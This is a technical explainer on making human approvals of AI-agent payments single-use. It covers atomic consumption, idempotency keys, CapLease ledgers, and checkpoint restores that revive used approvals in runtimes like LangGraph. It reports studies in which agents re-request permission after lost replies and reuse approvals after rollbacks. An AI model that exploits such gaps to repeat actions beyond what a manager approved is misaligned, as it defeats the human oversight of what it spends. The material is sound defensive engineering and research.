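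The agent then returns with the identifier. The gateway changes the status from "approved" to "consumed" in one atomic step and makes the payment using its own stored description. If the agent sends the details again with a different amount or account, the gateway reports a mismatch and pays nothing. A thief who copies the identifier can at most trigger the payment to the supplier that the manager approved.

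In another mode, ASU issues a short-lived token instead of making the payment itself. The token contains a hash of the payment, an audience, an expiry and a nonce, and the payment service checks all of these. The service must keep its own record of used nonces, because the gateway can't detect how many times someone presents the token.

These checks take little time. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that required approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the manager's passkey. The measurements exclude network delay and the manager's reading time.

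### The proof of single use

Kodathala and colleagues also checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that the model has none. The simulated agent could see everything the gateway sent it and every signature from the phone, and could send any message. Tamarin proved that the gateway carries out at most one action for each approval identifier, however many sessions run at once.

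The proof of single use needed none of the assumptions that several of the other proofs did, such as that the manager reads the trusted details and not the agent's explanation, or that the page shows the same payment that the phone signs. The gateway changes the status the same way whether or not the manager was paying attention.

The researchers then removed the consumption step from the model. Their Tamarin analysis showed that one approval could now cause several executions, while the other main properties still held. The signature covered the right payment, the manager had approved it, and an outsider could verify this. Schrock reports a similar comparison for EP, in which leaving out consumption let somebody replay the same receipt.

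Single use doesn't guarantee the other properties either. Kodathala and colleagues modeled an approval that wasn't tied to any particular action, and it still passed the test for single use. An agent could use such an approval for only one payment, but that payment could be $5,000 to a stranger.

The ASU model includes neither nonces nor expiry. The researchers left out the nonce because each approval already has a fresh identifier that serves the same purpose, and because omitting it gives the attacker more opportunities to reuse signatures. Because the model has no expiry, the proof does not cover whether the gateway refuses an approval after fifteen minutes, so the company has to rely on tests of the actual program to check this.

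Tamarin also treats each step in a model as indivisible. A program that follows the same design but reads and writes the status in separate steps could still let two workers make the payment. The proof limits executions per identifier, and a new request for the same payment gets a new identifier. It therefore doesn't rule out semantic replay if the manager approves the new request too.

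## Retries that repeat an approved action under a new token

When a $500 payment succeeds but the bank's confirmation gets lost, the agent may ask for permission again. If the issuer tracks only tokens, it then creates a second one from the manager's original approval, and the company pays $1,000 even though each token was used only once.

Xu and colleagues therefore define semantic replay by the approval's budget, which is the number of times the manager allowed the payment. Recording that the approval itself has been used stops a second payment, but it doesn't show whether the first one went out, so the agent may stop even though the supplier hasn't been paid.

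### Recording the use before or after the payment

The company's database and the bank's systems are separate, so the enforcement point can't update both in one step. It has to update one first, and it may crash before it updates the other.

If the system marks the approval as used before paying the supplier, a crash between the two steps can leave the supplier unpaid, so the payment happens at most once. If it pays first, it may find the approval still marked unused after a crash and pay again, so the payment happens at least once. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both guarantees as relatively simple to provide and an exactly-once guarantee as more difficult.

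A developer sometimes has to choose between the risk of repeating a step and the risk of skipping it. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* documents a toolkit for programs that resume after an interruption. By default, the toolkit starts a step without waiting for a record of the start to be saved, and runs the step again after a crash. In the at-most-once setting, it waits for that record, and after a crash it reports an interruption instead of repeating the step. AWS recommends this setting for charging a payment card. The setting covers only a single attempt, so the developer also has to turn off automatic retries. AWS writes that the two together make the step run exactly once, but if the program crashes just after saving the start record, the step may not run at all.

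For a $500 payment, recording first is the safer order, but somebody then has to find out what happened after every crash.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver carries it out only once, even if it arrives several times. The company sends the bank "pay $500 to this account" with the key K1. The bank pays and stores K1 with its reply. If the company sends the same request with K1 again, the bank returns the stored reply without paying again. This lets the company record its intention before the payment and repeat the request after a crash.

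According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of the payment company's API stores the reply to the first request and returns it for every retry, even if the reply was a general server error. It also compares the retry's details with the original's, so a retry with K1 and $5,000 produces an error. If the original request failed validation, the API stores nothing, and the sender can correct the request and try again.

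A stored server error can lead an agent to pay twice. Repeating the request with K1 returns the same error, so the agent may try a new key. That would start a new payment, even though the first may have succeeded. The second version of Stripe's API handles this better, because retrying with the same key makes Stripe try to finish the failed work.

Receivers don't keep keys forever. Stripe may delete them once they are at least 24 hours old, and Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. After that, the receiver treats an old key as new, so an agent that pays on Monday, loses the reply and retries with K1 on Thursday could pay again. The company should stop automatic retries before the receiver can delete the key, and then look up the payment in the bank's records or call the bank.

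These keys still have no finished internet standard, but Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026) propose one in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft that an IETF working group has adopted. Under the draft, a receiver should report a conflict if a second request with the same key arrives while the first is still running, and should refuse a request that reuses a key with different details. The existing versions it lists, including those from Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and Square, use several different names for the key. A bank that ignores the key will pay twice without returning an error, and the draft warns that a sender can't assume a receiver honors the key unless the receiver's documentation says so.

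### Checking before trying again

If a bank doesn't accept keys, the agent can check for the first payment before it sends another. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes wrapping the agent's tools in a program that makes this check before every retry. Capable models often check without being told to. When Li told agents to carry out each action exactly once, the six strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the runs where the service had acted but its reply was lost.

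The check fails when the first request is still on its way. Li proves this by comparing a request that never reached the bank with one that is stuck in a queue and that the bank will carry out later. In both cases, the agent sees a timeout and then an account history without the payment.

Suppose the agent always gets the supplier paid within ten minutes in the first situation. To do that, it must send a second request within those ten minutes. It has the same information in the second situation, so it does the same there. If the queue holds the original request for longer than ten minutes plus the time a payment takes to appear in the history, the bank pays twice. Checking alone can guarantee a single payment only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

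In Li's tests, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the original request took effect 90 seconds late. In all 123 runs where an agent waited at least a minute before resending the request, it still caused a duplicate. Most of these agents had allowed time for the records to update, but not for the original request to take effect.

A program can solve the problem by waiting longer than the true delay, provided somebody knows that delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds and the program waited two minutes before checking, 99% of runs succeeded exactly once. But when Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, even a program that assumed a limit of an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. With keys on every action and a program that attached them, 94% of runs succeeded, in an average of 1.5 minutes.

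Agents duplicated about 30% of actions when the service offered an unreliable way to look up results and no protection against repeats, but only 13% when it offered no lookup. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator.

Many software libraries automatically resend a failed request several times before the model receives any error. When Li added this behavior, the share of runs that succeeded exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

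### Keeping the same key

A key helps only if every attempt carries the same one. AWS warns about programs that generate a random key outside a saved step. When such a program restarts, it generates a different key, and the receiver treats the retry as a new payment. The program should create the key once, save it and reuse it.

When Li let every action carry a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agent reused the original key in 432 retries of delayed requests, and none caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of those retries caused a duplicate. The agent changed the key in two retries, and both caused duplicates.

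Some models also choose the wrong key when they see two. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told models which key belonged to the original request, then added a line with a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, Luna used the wrong key 11 times and left the task unresolved 19 times. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

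Liu and colleagues tested models on four simulated software tasks with reasoning switched off, and chose the misleading label themselves, so Luna may do better in ordinary use. The company can avoid relying on Luna to choose the key by having the enforcement point always attach it.

### One-time grants in SUDP

An agent can also cause a second payment by asking for new permission instead of repeating the old request. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol that prevents many kinds of misuse but isn't built to catch this one. Its main purpose is to keep passwords and other credentials away from the agent. A separate program, the custodian, holds the company's bank credential and works as follows:

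1. The agent proposes the $500 payment to the custodian.
2. The custodian creates a random value that works once and lasts a few minutes, and sends it to the manager's device with the payment details.
3. The manager reviews the payment, and the device signs a hash of the details and the random value. This signed permission is called a grant.
4. The custodian uses up the random value and checks the expiry, the details and the signature.
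5. The custodian pays with the bank credential and gives the agent only the result.

The custodian uses up the random value before it finishes its checks, so the manager has to sign again if a later check fails. Thallapelly's format instead records its nonce last, so that an altered copy can't invalidate a genuine approval. Yu and colleagues require an authenticated and encrypted connection from the manager's device to the custodian, which makes it harder to submit an altered copy.

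Each grant also states how many times the custodian may carry out the action before the expiry, which is once for the $500 payment. The custodian can therefore reject a second use of the same grant, but the protocol has no rule that connects two grants for the same invoice. If the reply is lost and the agent gets a second grant, the custodian pays again.

### CapLease

Xu and colleagues designed CapLease to connect the two requests. Its central record, the ledger, has one entry for the manager's decision, and every token or grant has to draw on that entry. They define an authorization as

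α = (σ, e, b)

- σ is the action. It combines the user, the operation, its complete details and the target, such as a $500 payment to this account for this invoice.
- e is the confirmation event, the particular occasion on which the manager said yes.
- b is the budget, the number of times the action may happen.

The ledger allows only one entry for each pair of action and confirmation. Suppose the manager's confirmation is numbered C-41 and has a budget of one. The first request creates an entry for this payment and C-41. When the agent asks again after the timeout, the ledger returns the existing entry, with no additional budget. A helper agent can receive part of the budget, but the main agent then loses that part.

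Each permitted use of the approval is a slot that passes through three states. An "issued" slot is available. Before contacting the bank, the enforcement point changes the slot to "prepared" in one atomic step, so only one of several competing workers succeeds. This step is like the change from "approved" to "consumed" in an ordinary consumption record. The slot becomes "committed" after the bank returns a receipt for the payment.

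The prepared state deals with the choice between recording before and recording after. It records that a payment may have started and that its result is unknown. It also fixes the idempotency key, which CapLease calculates as

k = H(entry number, slot number, tool)

where H is a hash function. All three inputs are already in the ledger or fixed by the action, so a restarted program calculates the same key as the one that crashed. The bank's receipt must contain this key before the slot can become committed.

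The following table applies these rules to a crash at four different moments.

| When the system crashes | State after the restart | Result if the bank honors the key | Result if the bank ignores the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | Issued | The agent pays once | The agent pays once |
| After preparation, before the bank receives the request | Prepared | The retry makes the first payment | The retry makes the first payment |
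| After the bank pays, before the receipt arrives | Prepared | The bank returns the first receipt | The bank pays another $500 |
| After the receipt is in the ledger | Committed | Nobody retries | Nobody retries |

The key doesn't remove one risk in the second row. CapLease checks the expiry before preparation, and recovery then continues from the prepared state. If the system crashes on Monday and recovers on Thursday, the retry could make the first payment three days after the approval expired, by which time the supplier may have cancelled the invoice. The company should set a deadline for recovery and check the invoice again before any retry that might be the first real payment.

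### Three limits and the argument for them

CapLease is meant to keep three numbers within the budget b: how many slots the ledger issues for an authorization, how many it admits for execution, and how many real effects follow. For a single $500 payment, each must be at most one.

The proof takes them in order. There is only one ledger entry for each action and confirmation, and that entry has only b slots, so the ledger can't issue more than b. Only one worker can move a slot from issued to prepared, so the number admitted can't exceed the number issued. Every retry of a prepared slot carries the same key, so a bank that honors the key makes at most one payment per slot. Together these steps give

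effects ≤ admitted ≤ issued ≤ b

If the bank ignores the key, the first inequality fails. CapLease still issues and admits only one slot, but the bank may pay for it twice, as in the table's third row.

The proof also assumes that the ledger never returns to an earlier state, that every retry of one approval request carries the same confirmation number, and that the system recognizes equivalent actions. If the manager double-clicks "approve" and the application records two confirmations, the ledger accepts two authorizations. The application should create the confirmation number when it sends the approval request, so that repeated clicks on that request produce the same confirmation.

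In CapLease, the agent carries an authenticated copy of the ledger entry. Xu and colleagues also built a server ledger version, in which the details stay on the server and the agent holds only a reference to them. Both versions use the same states and protect equally against replay, so a company that already has a central approval database could add these rules to it without adopting a new token format. IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), an Internet-Draft about spending limits, similarly combines a signed receipt with a shared, durable record of spending across retries.

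### How often agents asked again

Xu and colleagues first tested how agents respond to an uncertain result. Models from three families attempted 282 high-risk actions under four kinds of uncertainty, with three repetitions each, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 runs (39.8%).

| What the researchers imposed | Runs with an equivalent new request |
|---|---|
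| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The 39.8% isn't a rate for agents in real use, because the researchers made the outcome of every run uncertain and gave the four kinds of uncertain outcome equal weight. If one payment in a thousand lost its acknowledgement, and agents asked again 58% of the time, a company with 100,000 payments would see 58 repeated requests. At $500 each, $29,000 would be at risk, which is still worth preventing.

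The CapLease figure also counts requests rather than payments. Li's 0.5% for lost replies counts completed duplicates, and it comes from capable models that could usually look up the first result and were told to act exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, the duplicate rate for failures that a lookup could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across six models. The two studies are therefore compatible. The CapLease paper is a preprint, and nobody outside the team appears to have reproduced its results yet.

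### What the controls stopped

A system that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. SUDP also rejected reuse of the original grant but allowed all the new grants. CapLease and the server ledger allowed none of the repeated requests, and the legitimate first action always succeeded.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SUDP. As Yu and colleagues describe the protocol, the manager's device signs a fresh random value for each grant, so a second grant needs a second signature. But in the test, SUDP received new grants under the original confirmation. The result therefore applies more directly to systems where software issues another grant from an earlier confirmation than to those where the manager has to sign again. If the manager did sign again, CapLease would also have a new confirmation, and both systems would allow the second payment.

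A separate test with 282 workflows compared these designs with Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, three published systems that decide which actions an agent may take. The percentages show how often each problem got through.

| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed details | New token for a used approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
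| Durable record only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with permission check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the 0% and 100% figures follow from the designs. A system with no record linking two tokens will always accept the second, so the table is better evidence of what each design covers than of how often it would fail in practice.

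The crash tests are better evidence of whether the program works. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes in 12,000 schedules that covered twelve points of failure. No used authorization became available again, and when the receiving service honored the key, no action happened twice. In a control test with a service that ignored keys, the action did happen twice when the crash came after the effect but before the receipt. CapLease also let agents use their whole budget in all 1,128 legitimate cases, with budgets from one to ten, so it didn't achieve safety by refusing everything. The three transitions took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

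### After a refusal

An agent that receives only "denied" may try the payment in another form or abandon a task that it could have finished safely. Xu and colleagues found that, of 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 without structured feedback and 37 with it. They completed 55 when they also used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measured the opposite problem, agents that retry when no retry is safe. Agents retried after 48.2% of refusals when the message reported only a version change and they could read a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 26.6% with the current data attached. It was 5.2% when the message also reported that a required condition had failed, and 1.6% when the message named the condition and its current value.

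After a lost reply, the ledger should therefore return something like "the bank paid this invoice at 10:01, and this is the receipt". A message that the token has expired or been used could lead the agent to request another.

### When two requests are the same payment

All of this depends on recognizing the second request as a repeat. An agent might first write "$500" and later "500.00 USD", or add spaces to the account number. If the system hashes the text as written, the same payment gets two different hashes. The payment tool needs its own rules for converting amounts, currencies and account numbers to a standard form before hashing.

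Xu and colleagues tested such rules on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects, across 27 high-risk tools. Without tool-specific rules, 13.9% of the equivalent pairs were not recognized as equivalent. With them, the share fell to 0.9%, or three pairs. The rules never treated two calls with different effects as equivalent, although zero errors in 324 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 1%. CapLease rejects calls that it can't classify.

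If CapLease doesn't recognize a retried payment as a repeat, the agent has to ask the manager again, because the earlier confirmation covers only the original action. The manager may well approve the new request, since the first payment appears never to have gone out. An approval screen should therefore show similar recent payments, especially any whose result is still unknown.

The rules also rely on correct tool descriptions. When the researchers deliberately labeled tools that change data as read-only, unsafe actions got through in 97.1% of 9,584 security cases because the permission check no longer treated them as risky. Signing a description doesn't help if whoever wrote it mislabeled the tool.

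The opposite error is to merge two payments when the manager wants both. A supplier might deliver the same $500 order twice in a week. If the invoice number is part of the action, the two payments have different identities. Without it, they look the same, and the system needs information beyond the payment details to tell a retry from a second purchase.

An idempotency key made only from the payment details can't distinguish a retry from a second, identical payment. AWS advises developers to derive the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the contents of the request. That keeps the key stable during retries, but if one workflow handles two deliveries with identical payment requests, both payments get the same key. The bank returns the first receipt for the second payment, the agent reports success, and the supplier is still owed $500. If each attempt gets a random key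 instead, a retry can pay for the same delivery twice.

CapLease bases its key on the ledger entry, which belongs to a particular confirmation. If the manager approves the second delivery separately, the new confirmation produces a new entry and a new key. The manager can also approve two payments at once with a budget of two, and each slot then gets its own key. But the agent must not be able to create a confirmation or raise the budget itself, even if it believes another payment is due.

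Developers can test for both errors before they release a system. Biometric Update describes a test in which the service saves a confirmed request but the reply times out. When the same request is sent again, the service must return the original tracking number without creating a second record. For payments, developers should also test two identical $500 payments that were approved separately, and check that the bank receives two different keys and the supplier gets $1,000.

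## Approvals stored in paused and restored runs

An agent runtime can save a run while a manager decides whether to approve a $500 payment, then resume it when the manager answers. The saved copy, called a checkpoint, contains the conversation, the results so far and the pending payment call.

Many runtimes also save checkpoints between steps, so a run can resume after a crash or return to an earlier point after a mistake. LangGraph, a toolkit from LangChain for building agents out of separate steps, saves one after every step. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe to Resume?* that LangGraph has no default limit on how many checkpoints it keeps, so an old one may still be available months later.

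If an approval is stored only as a flag in the checkpoint, restoring an earlier copy also restores the flag's earlier value, so an approval that the agent has already used becomes unused again.

### One approval and three checkpoints

Suppose the runtime saves three checkpoints on Monday. Checkpoint A, at 9:00, contains the $500 payment call but no answer from the manager. Checkpoint B, at 14:00, adds the manager's approval. The agent pays at 14:01, and checkpoint C then records the payment and marks the approval as used.

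On Tuesday an accountant notices that the agent booked the invoice to the wrong department. A developer restores checkpoint B so the agent can redo the booking. The runtime finds a pending payment with a stored approval and pays the supplier another $500, although nobody has clicked "approve" since Monday.

A consumption record in a separate database prevents this, because restoring the run doesn't change that database. The table assumes that the company gives the approval request an identifier before saving checkpoint A, and that every checkpoint contains this identifier.

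| Checkpoint restored | Approval is a flag in the run | Consumption record is outside the run |
|---|---|---|
| A, before the answer | The agent asks the manager again and may pay again | The agent gets the first receipt |
| B, after the answer and before the payment | The agent pays another $500 | The agent gets the first receipt |
| C, after the payment | The agent doesn't pay | The agent doesn't pay |

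The second payment can happen without a developer's involvement. If the server crashes at 14:01, after the bank has paid but before the runtime has saved checkpoint C, the runtime resumes from checkpoint B, the latest copy.

Wu and colleagues produced this double payment in a LangGraph workflow where one step both paid an invoice and fetched the receipt. The payment went through, but the receipt request failed. LangGraph saved progress only when the step finished, so recovery restored a state in which the user had approved the payment but the agent hadn't yet made it. The agent paid again under the same approval. Fetching the receipt in a separate step would shorten the time between the payment and the next checkpoint, but a crash could still happen between them.

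### What a restore can't undo

Developers may restore an old checkpoint when an agent makes a mistake after hours of work, because starting over would waste everything it did before the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together and adds notes from earlier attempts so that the agent can do better next time. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a system with the same purpose, also restores files that the agent has changed, but according to its description, this can't retract an email.

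Saving more of the computer's state doesn't help with the payment. Of the 12 checkpoint systems Wu and colleagues examined, some save only the agent's progress and others save all files and running programs, but none includes the bank's records. Removing text from the conversation does even less. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing text reverses neither a file change nor a request to an outside service. The paper also cites a test in which leftover data on the model's server changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text. A developer therefore can't assume that a restored agent will behave exactly as it did before.

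A restored agent might not reuse its original idempotency key. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that generated a random reference for each transfer, with a simulated bank that used the reference to recognize duplicates. All ten runs restored to a checkpoint before the transfer produced a duplicate, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. After a restore, the model rewrote the request with a new reference, so the bank accepted it as a new transfer.

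A key saved in checkpoint B would survive the restore, but the bank may have deleted its copy by then. So the company has to keep its own record for longer than it keeps its checkpoints.

Zheng and colleagues also restored an agent to just after it had received a single-use approval token. When the service checked only the signature, both attempts to reuse the token succeeded. When the service kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two successes are a very small sample, but a signature check alone can't detect reuse.

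Saving the run at a different moment doesn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues tested saving before and after the action in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the action and the checkpoint. Recovery wrongly repeated or skipped the action in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, and in 93 when it saved first. The rates are so high because the failure always came at the worst moment. In ordinary benchmark tasks, they found a lost record of an outside action in only 40 of 1,735 runs. But few of those tasks affected anything outside the agent's own computer, whereas an agent that pays invoices does so all day.

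### The October 2026 audit

Kodathala and colleagues included single use in their audit of ten agent runtimes. They replaced the language model with a stub, a short program that returns fixed responses, so that the outcome depended only on the runtime. They then tried to reuse an approval in three ways:

- **Same-call replay:** using the approval again for the call it had already authorized.
- **Rollback and replay:** restoring the run to an earlier state and resuming it.
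- **Cross-call replay:** using the approval for a different call.

| Result | Runtimes and versions |
|---|---|
| Single use until somebody restores an earlier state | OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1, LangGraph 1.2.15, Google ADK 2.12.0, Agno 3.1.3, Pydantic AI 2.56.0 |
| Single use in all tests | Approval gates in CrewAI 1.15.27 and AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 |
| Not run; the code suggests partial protection | OpenClaw 2026.10.3 |
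| The test didn't apply | smolagents 1.26.0, MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 |

In the five runtimes in the first row, the approval has no nonce or expiry of its own. The runtime records in the run's state that the approval has been used, and a rollback removes that record.

The gates in CrewAI and AutoGen passed because they require a new approval for every call, so the checkpoint contains no approval that a later call could reuse. If a developer restored Monday's run, the manager would get a new request for the same $500. This protects the company from paying twice only if the manager remembers the first payment or the screen shows it. In CrewAI, code that runs after the approval can still change the details of the call, which single use doesn't prevent.

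Same-call replay executed the action twice in Agno 3.0.9 and 3.0.10, but only once in 3.1.3. A rollback still led to a second execution in 3.1.3, so a developer who tested only same-call replay would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

Kodathala and colleagues also wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, three proprietary coding agents, but didn't run them. They only read OpenClaw's code, because its approval process needs a real model. The audit shows that a second execution is possible in the five runtimes but doesn't measure how often it happens. It also covers only the approval feature each runtime documents. A company that builds on LangGraph can store approvals with a nonce in its own database and allow only a trusted service to resume runs.

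### Code that runs again after a pause

An agent can repeat an action even when nobody restores an earlier state. According to LangChain's documentation for LangGraph, a step that pauses for an answer restarts from its beginning when it resumes, so any code before the pause runs again. For example, a step might pay one supplier and then ask the manager about paying a second. When the manager answers, the step starts over and pays the first supplier again, unless something else prevents it.

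One remedy is to end the step before the pause and ask the manager for approval in the next step. In the forum post *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complained that this felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer had found an internal flag that shows when a step is resuming, but it also turns on for ordinary retries.

Splitting a run into separate steps helps avoid repeated work after a pause, but not after every crash. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, found that LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat completed steps when a run resumed after an approval. But after a crash, it repeated finished work even when it had already saved the result. Khan stopped a two-step run after each of its five save operations. In all four cases where the run was still incomplete, it repeated finished work when restarted.

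The documentation for LlamaIndex Workflows tells developers to "make any preceding work safe to re-execute", and Khan found that the software did re-execute it. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run won't repeat completed work, but version 1.15.2 repeated it. CrewAI's own data showed only one execution of the step, and the second appeared only in a separate log. If the step had been a $500 payment, the agent's records would show one payment and the bank statement two. Developers should therefore count payments at the receiving end when they test a restore.

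A third toolkit, pydantic-graph, would not restore a run that had crashed during a step. That prevented a repeated action, but the run could never finish.

### A changed answer and several servers

A manager may also want to reopen an old request and change the answer. Khan resumed the same LangGraph checkpoint twice, first with a yes and then with a no. LangGraph saved the no but returned the result of the yes both times. The fault appeared in all 80 further runs with two Claude models. In a separate trial, the agent repeated the action with the old value after the tester had edited the decision. A manager who reopened a request to lower a payment from $500 to $300 could therefore cause a second payment of $500.

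A network may deliver the same approval twice, so LangGraph reuses the first answer to avoid treating the copy as a new approval. This rule is useful, but it causes the fault because an accidental copy can look identical to a deliberate second approval. Khan proves that no runtime can handle both correctly unless the message includes something to distinguish them, such as a new number for each deliberate attempt.

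LangGraph ignored a duplicate approval if the run had already finished, but when two processes resumed the same paused run at the same time, both carried out the action in all ten repetitions. With sixteen processes, one approval led to sixteen actions. LangGraph doesn't permanently mark the approval as used until the approved step has finished, so a slow step leaves more time for duplicates. When the step took two seconds, four processes that arrived up to a second apart all carried out the action. Khan made the processes collide on purpose, but a queue that delivers the same message to two servers could also cause a collision.

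### Long waits with single-use approvals

With Cloudflare's saved workflows, no agent has to run while the manager decides. If a company instead kept the agent running and never saved the run, a restart would lose the request, and the agent would occupy a server all week for one answer.

TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture*, from the documentation for a web development toolkit, describes a way to pause a run without storing anything on the server. The browser sends back the message history with the answer, and the server rebuilds the pending call from it. TanStack warns that this mode doesn't guarantee that an action happens exactly once or that it is protected against replay or restarts. The company running the agent would also have little control over which copy of the history came back.

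Saving the run while it waits works well in itself. Khan killed processes in three runtimes while they were waiting for an answer. In each one the request survived, and the action happened once after the answer arrived. The company can therefore keep its checkpoints and move the approval out of them:

1. Before the runtime saves the run, the approval service creates an entry with an identifier and the exact payment. The checkpoint contains the identifier but no decision.
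2. The manager's answer goes to the approval service, which stores it with an expiry and wakes the run.
3. The enforcement point looks up the identifier and ignores any yes in the checkpoint. It changes the status from "approved" to "consumed" in one atomic step and pays with an idempotency key derived from the identifier.
4. The enforcement point stores the bank's receipt in the same entry.
5. If a restored run presents the identifier again, the enforcement point returns the receipt. If there is no receipt yet, it treats the payment as one with an unknown result and checks with the bank.

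The request can then wait for a month, but the approval expires fifteen minutes after the manager gives it. On Tuesday the developer can restore checkpoint B, and the agent corrects the booking with Monday's receipt. Several servers can load the same run, but only one can change the status. Khan tested a similar fix, an optional add-on for LangGraph that claims the answer in a shared database before the approved step starts. It let one process continue and blocked all the others, even when the processes ran on different machines.

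The identifier doesn't help if the developer restores a checkpoint from before the agent made the request, because the agent then writes a new request with a new identifier. Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action and having a second language model compare new calls with the log after a restore. If the call is the same in substance, the agent gets the old response. If the payee or amount differs, somebody has to explicitly start a new branch of the run. The researchers haven't built this system yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. For invoices, searching past payments by invoice number may be enough.

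The approval database also needs its own backups, because restoring a whole server would roll back its records along with the run. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored a database snapshot. If a disk failure forces the company to restore the approval database, it should void every approval from before the restore, compare its records with the bank's, and ask the manager again about any invoice that is still unpaid.

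## Approvals that cover many later actions

Suppose the supplier sends the company a $500 invoice every month, and by the fourth approval request the manager would rather not be asked. Many agent products offer a button for this, with a label such as "Yes, and don't ask again". Clicking it creates a standing approval, which covers actions the agent hasn't proposed yet.

A standing approval can't be limited to a single use, because the manager wants the agent to use it repeatedly. It also can't require an exact match with the approved payment, since next month's invoice will have a new number and perhaps a different amount. The company has to decide which later payments are similar enough to be covered and when the approval expires.

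### How long "don't ask again" lasts

Such buttons have been used most in coding agents. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can choose not to be asked again about `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers versions of the command that the user hasn't seen. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, Claude Code saves the rule in a settings file and applies it to future sessions anywhere in the same repository (the folder that holds the project and its history), but permission to edit files ends with the session. A version from May, Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, gave the duration of a command rule as "permanently per project directory and command".

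OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a guide from May 2026, when a user adds a command to the allow-list, Codex writes a rule to a file in the user's home folder and skips the prompt on later runs. Codex reads that file at every startup, so the rule applies in every project the user opens. A guide to Codex hosted by Mintlify describes a shorter-lived approval, which covers identical operations until the user restarts the program.

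According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, users of the Copilot agent in the VS Code editor could choose among three durations for their approval of each tool.

| Product and choice | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, "don't ask again" for a command | Commands that match the saved pattern, in one repository | When somebody deletes the rule |
| Claude Code, file edits | Further edits | At the end of the session |
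| Codex, "accept for session" | Identical operations | When the user restarts Codex |
| Codex, allow-list | Commands with the same beginning, in any project | When somebody deletes the rule |
| Copilot in VS Code | One tool | At the end of the session, or never, for one workspace or for all |

The permanent rules have no field for an end date. A Claude Code rule consists of a tool's name and an optional pattern. A Codex rule consists of the beginning of a command, a decision, a reason and some test examples. A user who wants to stop the approval prompts for one afternoon has to remember to delete the rule afterwards.

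Both makers put more effort into limiting what a rule covers. Claude Code offers the lasting options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow, and a rule for the search command `find` doesn't extend to searches that delete what they find. Codex asks every time a connected app describes its own action as destructive, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow rules such as `cargo test` over broad ones such as `python`. A rule for `python` covers any program in that language, including one the agent wrote a minute ago. For the supplier, the equivalent mistake would be a rule allowing "the payment tool" when the manager meant this account and about $500.

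Kodathala and colleagues found a narrower design in OpenClaw's code, where an "allow always" approval applies only to the same arguments in the same folder.

People want rules that last. The blog post *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a Claude Code user who wrote more than 80 patterns and spent a week testing different ways of writing them, but still got prompts whenever the agent chained several commands together. The author blames the software for matching the whole chain as one text. According to Anthropic's documentation from May, the software checks each command in the chain separately, but always prompts when a chain both changes folder and runs the version-control tool `git`, as the post's example does.

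Saved rules now decide fewer cases because many Claude Code sessions start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes this mode as the built-in default.

### Five minutes of sudo

Reusable approvals long predate AI agents. On Linux and similar systems, a user types `sudo` before a command to run it with administrator rights. The system asks for the user's password, then doesn't ask again for five minutes, or fifteen on some versions of Linux. Each use restarts the timer, so someone who runs a `sudo` command every four minutes can work all day after entering the password once.

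By default, sudo also limits this grace period to the terminal window where the user entered the password. It keeps a separate record for each window, with the terminal session's identifier and start time. The user has to enter the password again in a second window, and a new session that happens to get an old identifier doesn't inherit the approval.

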